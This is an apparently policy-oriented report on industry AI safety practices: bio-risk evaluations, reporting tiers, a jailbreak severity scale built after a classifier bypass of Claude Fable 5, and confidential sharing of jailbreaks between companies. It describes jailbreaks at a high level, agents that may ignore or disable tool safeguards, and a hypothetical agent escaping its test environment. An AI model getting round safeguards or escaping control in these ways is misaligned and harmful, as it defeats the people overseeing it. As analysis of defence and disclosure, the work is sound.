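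The fund's best-known product is SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It is meant to test tacit knowledge, which a model cannot easily copy from a textbook. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* cites the research group Epoch AI, which considers the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than two older benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. SecureBio gives the question set to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

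Human experts averaged 22.1% on the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58%. Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable, so the test is no longer useful for telling its leading models apart.

The maker of the Beam model also used the test recently, but only in part. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the benchmark's 279 questions because they need images, which leaves 107 text questions. The total of 279 is 43 lower than the Forum's figure, so the two developers may have different versions. The fund has given developers a common test but no common way of running it, and Beam's result is not comparable with Anthropic's, although both carry the same name.

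The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, also paid for a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Nobody received any scientific instruction beyond safety training.

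Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

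The trial had nine completions in total, too few to detect a modest benefit. Still, it is evidence against treating a high benchmark score as proof that novices can now do the work. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a significant difference between novices with and without AI on every computer-based benchmark except one on long-form virology. Models may help people much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. However, the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those on sale in late 2026.

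### Three tiers for reporting results

Once a company has evaluation results, it must decide how much to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers.

- **Public.** This tier includes the research question, the models tested, an outline of the method, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a benchmark, the Forum asks for one sample question with any hazardous detail removed.
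- **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors may see full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and detailed analysis. The Forum mentioned itself as one such network, and its members signed their agreement on confidential exchange later the same month.
- **Private.** Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and unpublished question sets go only to those who need them, such as the model's developer or, where appropriate, a government agency.

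By default, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The tiers suggest where each item belongs if a company decides to share it, but they do not require the company to report anything.

### One test in a company's report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on the models' abilities and safeguards. The VCT score in it shows how far the Forum's terms fit a real case. Anthropic has since replaced both models with version 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the 5.1 card describes the biological tests in detail.

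By method, the VCT is clearly a benchmark. In the other classification, it fits best under hazardous knowledge, at the step where someone builds the weapon. The Forum's hazardous category includes the tacit knowledge needed to fix a failed step, and Anthropic uses the test as evidence about known biological weapons. This placement is less obvious because the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and often require a model to interpret an image, which suggests scientific reasoning. The test also belongs among the maximal capability evaluations of the general taxonomy, because Anthropic took several scores in this group of tests from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals would not lower them.

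The result is spread over all three reporting tiers.

| Information | Forum's tier | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Public, depending on results | Mythos 5.1 and two earlier Claude models |
| Score and human comparison | Public | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Sample question | Public, with hazards removed | None |
| Work done to bring out the model's abilities | Trusted networks, in detail | A brief mention of the version without safeguards and of new settings |
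| Full question set | Private, or trusted networks | Not published |

Anthropic followed the tiers fairly closely, apart from the missing sample question, and it says that earlier cards described the tests in detail. It also disclosed, though the Forum had not specifically asked for this, that its update to the software that runs the VCT had reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The reversal is a good reason to ignore small gaps between different companies' scores.

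The card's account of the test uses little of the Forum's vocabulary. Anthropic uses the terms "automated evaluations", "red teaming" and "uplift trials", and the last two are common well outside the Forum. The account does not mention the four categories or the reporting tiers, and it uses Anthropic's own name for the threshold, CB-1. The definition of CB-1 is close to the Forum's, but Anthropic probably supplied much of the Forum's wording, so the similarity is not evidence that the Forum influenced Anthropic.

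The model scored more than twice the experts' average, and in the card's summary Anthropic judges that it has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic is more cautious in the detailed sections, where it concludes from the automated tests that the model "may cross" the threshold and says that full confidence is difficult. Given this doubt, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold and applies the matching protections. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. Several members' frameworks include a threshold for this, but the Forum found full consensus only on the threshold for novices.

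### Secrecy and information hazards

A company could use the tiers to withhold awkward results. It decides which tier each item belongs in, and eight of the 18 items, including the names of the models tested and the main findings, can change tier depending on what the test found. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says, researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little more than an overall level of risk. The public would then see less detail about alarming results than about reassuring ones, and published studies would make AI look safer than it is.

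The argument for secrecy is that biological details are an information hazard. If a report revealed that a particular phrasing gets a named model to give working instructions for a named virus, an attacker could use it, and nobody could withdraw the report afterwards. Unlike the developer, most readers could do nothing to fix the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests limiting this secrecy by letting a company share a weakness more widely once it has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

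This is a convincing reason to withhold attack scenarios, hazardous questions and weaknesses that attackers can still exploit, but a poor reason to withhold some of the other material in the restricted tiers. In its advice on both detailed methods and training data, the Forum gives commercial confidentiality as well as the danger of misuse as a reason for secrecy. A company that withholds a method for commercial reasons can therefore cite the same guidance as one that withholds it to prevent an attack.

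The Forum's guidance is weakest on how testers drew out a model's abilities, which readers need to know to interpret a low score. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish these details, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that a company could publish the number of hours its testers spent. The Forum could have recommended this firmly, because the figure would help an attacker very little.

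Test thresholds are a similar case. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon, it set the level of concern at a fivefold improvement or more. Epoch AI complained that the origin of this figure was unclear, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*. A company can explain why it chose five instead of two without naming any pathogen.

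Some experts proposed to the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Outsiders have the most reason to check such a claim, and if it is true, the results contain little that an attacker could use. The Forum recorded this view without adopting it.

Researchers have sometimes published more than the tiers suggest. The Forum advised keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or private, but Hong and colleagues published their design, success criteria and statistics. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the findings first and control their release. Because the main result was reassuring, the trial does not show what the board would have released if AI had doubled the success rate.

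Review can also delay a test's publication. In June 2025 the Forum reported that Nemesys Insights had finished a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, also with money from the fund. The prompts were still unreleased, pending an information-hazard review, when the Forum compiled its annual report, which covers events up to November.

### Safeguards and AI agents

The group's fourth brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, July 2025), covers what a company can do about a model that has crossed the threshold. It describes 15 technical safeguards, grouped much as in the general report on mitigations a month earlier. It also covers defences outside the model, such as having DNA suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences.

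The brief marks which of its 15 safeguards appear in the six frameworks of Forum members. Only two appeared in all six: training a model to refuse harmful requests, and automatically monitoring what users ask and what the model answers. Seven appeared in some frameworks, and the remaining six were experimental or only proposals. The Forum listed the drawbacks of every safeguard but did not rank the safeguards or recommend a minimum set.

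By 2026 Anthropic was using some of the methods that the Forum had called experimental. It let vetted life scientists use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, a version of the access based on identity and context that the brief had described. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when ordinary users of Fable 5 asked about virology or toxicology, a different model, Opus 5, answered them. The Forum had evidently identified methods that a leading developer would find practical, but Anthropic is at least as likely to have adopted them because it needed to sell a powerful model to biologists without offering the same help to everyone as because of the Forum's work.

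The Frontier Model Forum's most recent brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers the use of specialised biological software by agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks. It distinguishes two dangers. An agent could make such software usable by people who lack the training for it, and it could help experts design something worse than they could alone. An agent might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, so a company that tests a model and a tool separately could miss what they can do together.

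The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluations need to test whether agents can use tools unaided, complete long sequences of work and restore abilities that a tool's makers removed. It cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. Companies would also have to monitor an agent's actions across many programs, because each exchange might look harmless on its own.

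The 2025 threshold concerned a novice using a chatbot. The brief extends the group's work beyond that case but does not propose a threshold for an agent that does the biological work itself. OpenAI's framework already had one in May 2025, for a model that could complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention, and the Forum had printed it in its own appendix.

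## A shared scale for rating jailbreaks, from one company's draft to version 1.0

The Forum's scale for rating cyber jailbreaks grew out of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026, so its history is better documented than that of most Forum practices.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a reply when a request looks like part of a cyberattack.

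Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a fellow member of the Forum, told US officials that its researchers had got past these safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. That evening the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

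The dispute was over how much the jailbreak mattered. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

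Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, but another lab with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

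An administration official gave Axios a different reason for concern, which was that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. The government seems to have focused on how powerful the model behind the safeguards was, while Anthropic focused on what this bypass added to the tools attackers already had. Both concerns are reasonable, and there was no agreed scale to settle which should decide the response.

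The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that the company was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. Anthropic therefore had commercial and political reasons to want a scale, as well as a technical one.

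### Other ways to score a jailbreak

Scoring systems already existed, though none was generally accepted. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10. The share of vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models affected for 15%, the share of harmful subjects on which the technique works for 30%, and the quality of the answers for 30%. For example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. The formula does not account for whether an attacker could have found the same answers elsewhere, which was the main issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

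The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed another scale while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends four axes:

- **Universality:** how many requests and subjects the technique works on.
- **Depth:** whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is.
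- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these resemble the categories that Anthropic and later the Forum adopted. Depth has no direct counterpart among those categories, though it can matter a great deal. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to agentic work. CNAS also wanted two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to run the assessment, while Anthropic's plan was for the companies to develop the scale.

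### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic outlined four scoring criteria on 30 June and said it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A fuller draft appeared within days, and Mitchell (2026) reported on it on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intended each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor chooses a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

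Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. If the gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0.

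Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

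The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The reasons Anthropic gave for raising it include an output dangerous enough by itself to need a response, a weakness that can't be fixed soon, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the risk materially worse.

Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the rating would be CJS-0 however easy the technique was to use. If the model had found it in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool could, the capability gain would have been above zero, and the assessor would have scored the other three axes and added them up. Even if the total were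 low because the technique found nothing else, the assessor could raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in common software among the reasons for doing so.

The power to raise a level is necessary because very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. A hypothetical jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability, but works on a single target, takes great effort to use and is unknown to attackers, would score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes. Another that helps slightly, on a few tasks, with some effort, and is moderately hard to find would score 1 on all four. Both would total 4 and start at the same level, though a government would probably care much more about the first.

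Amazon's report would probably have rated CJS-0 on this scale if Anthropic's comparison tests were right, because other models could do everything that Fable 5 had done. Capability gain is hard to leave out of any sensible scale, though a sceptic could object that Anthropic drew up one on which its own case looks trivial. CNAS, which did not side with Anthropic on the severity, also treated already-available capabilities as less serious.

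The draft measures gain against the tools that exist at the time, so it is also open to the risk creep that the Forum had described in its report on thresholds. A series of jailbreaks could each get a low rating while the help available to attackers grew.

### From the draft to version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum had published nothing on rating jailbreaks by the end of July 2026. In November it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the release on 10 November, a little over four months after Anthropic's draft.

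The Forum's announcement does not mention the draft, but the two have the same four categories in the same order.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "jailbreak" | Unusual prompting that bypasses safeguards | Reproducible technique that unlocks what safeguards are meant to restrict |
| Advance on existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
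| Range of uses | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort needed to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Combining the scores | Add them, then raise the level if necessary | A "tiered" method that combines all four |
| Companies named | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The same four and OpenAI |
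| Plans for revision | Open invitation to send feedback | Tests with different assessors, and comments until 21 December |

Most of the renaming is cosmetic, though "deployment" sounds milder than "weaponization". The new definition of a jailbreak is a more substantial change. It requires a reproducible technique, so a single lucky answer does not count. It also no longer refers to prompting, so it can cover ways of defeating safeguards that do not depend on how a user words a request.

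The announcement does not list version 1.0's tiers or the scores that separate them, so it is unclear whether version 1.0 keeps the draft's five levels. It also does not specify what a company should do after rating a jailbreak. In June Anthropic had wanted the shared framework to cover developers' responses as well as severity. Anthropic itself promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banks. The Frontier Model Forum says its ratings should help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first, but its announcement sets no time limit for fixing any of them.

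Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to version 1.0. Anthropic thanked the Forum's staff and security experts across the member companies, while Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework without describing their part in it. The announcement names no contributors from outside the industry.

The Forum's most visible addition is OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners in the summer. By then OpenAI had its own reasons to want a common scale. In July a UK agency found that universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities in GPT-5.6. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that they appeared to be at least as severe as those that had led to the controls on Fable 5. A universal jailbreak would score higher for breadth than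 the narrow one that Anthropic described, but there was no agreed way to compare them.

A scale also looks less self-serving coming from five competitors than from one company that has just lost the use of its main product for almost three weeks. Amazon, whose report had set off the restriction, publicly backed the same scale as Anthropic. The Forum contributed this added credibility, even if its announcement shows little change to the draft's method. The companies may have been able to produce the scale without the Forum, because four of the five had already begun working on it together.

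### Whether two assessors would reach the same rating

The Frontier Model Forum plans to continue testing whether different assessors give similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk. Its announcement gives no results, so version 1.0 provides a common vocabulary, but its ratings may not yet be a reliable measure of risk.

Capability gain is a likely source of disagreement because the assessor has to decide which existing tools to compare with the jailbroken model. The assessor then has to run those tools on the same tasks, and may not have time. Anthropic and its partners reviewed Amazon's report over two weeks, whereas the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. In a similar emergency, an official would have to guess the capability gain score or rely on the developer's figure.

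The other categories also leave room for judgement. An assessor who tries a technique on five tasks may think it narrow, while another who tries it on a hundred may find that it works on thirty. Ease of discovery depends on what attackers already know, which assessors can't observe directly and a leak can change overnight. If one assessor is one point stricter in every category, the totals will differ by four points. On a scale like the draft's, where each level is several times more serious than the last, that could mean treating a jailbreak as an emergency rather than a routine repair.

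A convincing trial would have company staff, government testers and independent researchers rate the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. Agreement among member firms alone would be weaker evidence, because people who helped write the scale might share unwritten assumptions about how to use it. Public commenters can criticise the method, but most will have no serious, unfixed jailbreaks to try it on. The Forum will consult its members when it reviews the comments, so the companies keep considerable influence over the next version.

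### The comparison with CVSS

Anthropic cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 mean high severity, and scores of 9.0 or more mean critical.

CVSS v4.0, the current version, bases its scores on expert comparisons rather than a simple sum of points. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare the groups, used the answers to rank them from least to most severe, and consulted experts again on where to draw the boundaries between levels. This lets experts rank a narrow but devastating flaw above a broad but minor one, even if a simple sum would make them equal. The makers of the jailbreak scale could do something similar once they had enough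 examples.

CVSS also shows how people can misuse a good severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them. The US cybersecurity agency no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers more of this context. Anthropic's four criteria have a similar gap. A jailbreak technique would get the same score whether it was used on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that can change a company's live systems, although the second case is much more dangerous.

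Resilient Cyber would also prefer a broader body to own the scale, because companies whose products are being assessed lack credibility if they alone control it. It favors OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, which is developing a scoring system for many kinds of AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies. Security teams could end up translating between two scales with overlapping supporters, which is the kind of confusion CVSS was supposed to end.

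### Who grades the reports

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reports about their own models by rules that outsiders usually cannot see. One company may have little interest in a finding that another treats as extremely serious. Developers have a motive to score successful attacks low because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside attacks. They may also fear that a written record of a danger would help someone sue them later.

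Both writers have direct experience of the problem. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He reports that, even with FAR.AI's contacts, companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

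According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers in August 2026 with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants could not discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's ban applied even to jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

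After the June restriction, Anthropic opened a much freer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone could submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company did not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treated cyber reports so differently from biological ones more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. The timing supports their view, although fixing one model may also do less to make the details of a biological weapon safe.

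A shared scale answers part of this criticism, and the two writers supported Anthropic's draft. If a company applies published rules to outside reports, a researcher can see which score seems wrong and dispute it. Two companies that rated the same report differently would also have to explain why. The draft bars a company from lowering the level once it is calculated, though the company could still choose low scores at the start.

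The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, while the most restrictive reporting rules apply to weapons. It does not change who assigns the scores, remove non-disclosure agreements, or require Google DeepMind and Meta to accept reports. The Forum's announcement does not provide for appeals of scores. Members can exchange jailbreaks privately through the Forum, but independent researchers have no right to take part.

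Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert should be able to review a company's rating. A company that overrode the expert would need a senior leader's approval and would include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and set a limited period of secrecy while the companies fix the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in much this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

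## Confidential sharing of threats and vulnerabilities between companies

In March 2025 all six of the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share warnings about frontier AI in confidence. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has to approach each developer separately, but a member firm can alert the other five through one channel. The Forum has published a summary of the agreement but not its text.

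### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share.

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might share the identity of a suspected attacker, a method of attack or the technical traces of an intrusion.
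- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category is the most commercially sensitive, because a firm that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also tells them how far its models have advanced.

If a tester at one firm finds a style of prompt that gets past the biological safeguards of several companies' models, the firm can send the technique and some sample prompts to the Forum's other members, who can try them on their own models and train their filters to catch them. But sharing is voluntary, so the firm can keep the finding to itself or wait until it has fixed its own model. The Forum does not mention any duty on the recipients to act.

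Only member firms receive the information. The Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical protections, but it does not specify whether every warning goes to all six companies or the sender can choose the recipients. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler form of sharing for material that was already public or about to be. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaking techniques and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

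The agreement also limits what recipients can do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, designing safety evaluations, strengthening safeguards and generating artificial training data to correct a known safety gap. Most of the nine explicitly exclude any purpose other than safety or security.

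These limits formally protect a firm's intellectual property, but they are presumably hard to enforce. An engineer who learns how a rival's model became able to carry out long hacking tasks can't forget it when she goes back to improving her own company's model. The Forum has not described any audit of how recipients use the information, or any penalty for misusing it.

### Why rivals need an agreement, and what antitrust law permits

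A firm that reports a weakness gives its competitors information they could use against it, such as by copying part of its safeguards or mentioning the flaw to a customer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum spent about a year working with member firms' experts and lawyers to define what the firms could exchange.

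Antitrust law was one reason lawyers were involved. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not make every exchange of information between competitors illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even exchanges of price information do not always harm competition. In a 2014 joint policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since it is usually technical and very different from sharing prices or business plans.

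The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides firmer protection. Under the Act, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. It does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of plans for future competition. Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so it is not a very secure basis for a permanent channel.

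The Act also covers only part of what the Forum's members want to share. An internet address from which hackers tried to steal a model is clearly a cyber threat indicator. A jailbreak may be one too, because the definition includes methods of defeating a security control. But a finding that a new model can help design a pathogen probably is not, because nobody has attacked a computer system. The firms would have to defend sharing such a finding under ordinary antitrust law, where the agreement's narrow scope and restrictions on use should help them.

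Joint decisions carry much more antitrust risk than shared warnings. Six companies that hear about a dangerous capability and independently delay their releases have probably done nothing unlawful. But if they promise one another to delay, they have agreed to restrict what they sell, and good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Forum describes an agreement to exchange information, with no promise to act together on it. This reduces the legal risk, but it also means the agreement can't prevent competitors from going ahead when a careful company holds back a model.

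The Forum still considers the law unclear. In testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can exchange under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. The official copy of his written statement is in the same document as *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), the statement of a Google executive who also testified.

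Export controls matter because giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The export controls on Fable 5 came eight days after the hearing.

### What has passed through the channel

The Frontier Model Forum first reported the results in its *Progress Update* of February 2026. It said members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single warning because a company can run the whole collection against each new model and see which old techniques work again.

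The Forum also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus enters human cells, for example, could come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. Refusing all such questions makes a model of little use to biologists, but answering them all may help an attacker. The Forum and its members wrote documents on how models should respond in biology and cybersecurity, and built sets of test questions to accompany them. This is the best evidence that the channel has produced something new, because the firms had to agree on an answer to a difficult question as well as share their findings.

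In February the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their models. By May it claimed that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across member firms. It gave no example of an improvement in either document, and it did not mention how many warnings the members had sent, how many of the six had contributed, or how long a warning typically took to arrive.

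Some of the secrecy is necessary, because unfixed jailbreaks are an information hazard and a company might stop contributing if the Forum identified its model as the vulnerable one. But companies can report a result without revealing the method. At the June hearing, Google's Sandra Joyce said her team had found criminals using an AI model to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google worked with the affected vendor to fix the flaw before the criminals could exploit it on a mass scale. Joyce didn't name the vendor, but she described the threat, the response and the outcome, which is more than the Forum has published about any warning shared through its channel.

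Numbers can also show problems that are missing from a general description. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed over 1,500 software vulnerabilities found with its Mythos model, but that only 6% had been fixed by 22 May. Saying only that Anthropic had "successfully shared" 1,500 vulnerabilities would have been just as true, but would have made the results look much better.

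### Companies outside the Forum

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. By September the Forum had not announced any outside participant, and the February update was still the latest item in its news list. A pilot could have begun privately, but there is no public sign of one.

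The delay matters because attackers can choose the least protected model. If a jailbreak works on eight companies' models and only the six that belong to the Forum fix it, an attacker can still use the other two. But each new participant increases the risk of a leak and gives existing members another competitor to worry about. The Forum would also have to decide whether a company must meet the Forum's usual safety standards before receiving warnings. Requiring this would exclude some of the developers with the weakest safeguards, whose users might benefit most.

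In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). These companies are among the Forum's largest members, but it is unclear how much of this work, if any, goes through the Forum.

### Sharing, reporting and response

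The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps participants prepare for future risks. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body after a particular event, normally because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

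If an AI agent gets out of its test environment and enters another company's computers, the developer's engineers respond by shutting it down, finding out which systems it reached and helping the other company repair them. If the law counts the event as a reportable incident, the developer must also notify the authorities, although the report does not itself enable them to stop the next agent. Later, the developer might explain to competitors how the agent got out. They could then check their own test environments, but they would have no power to investigate what went wrong.

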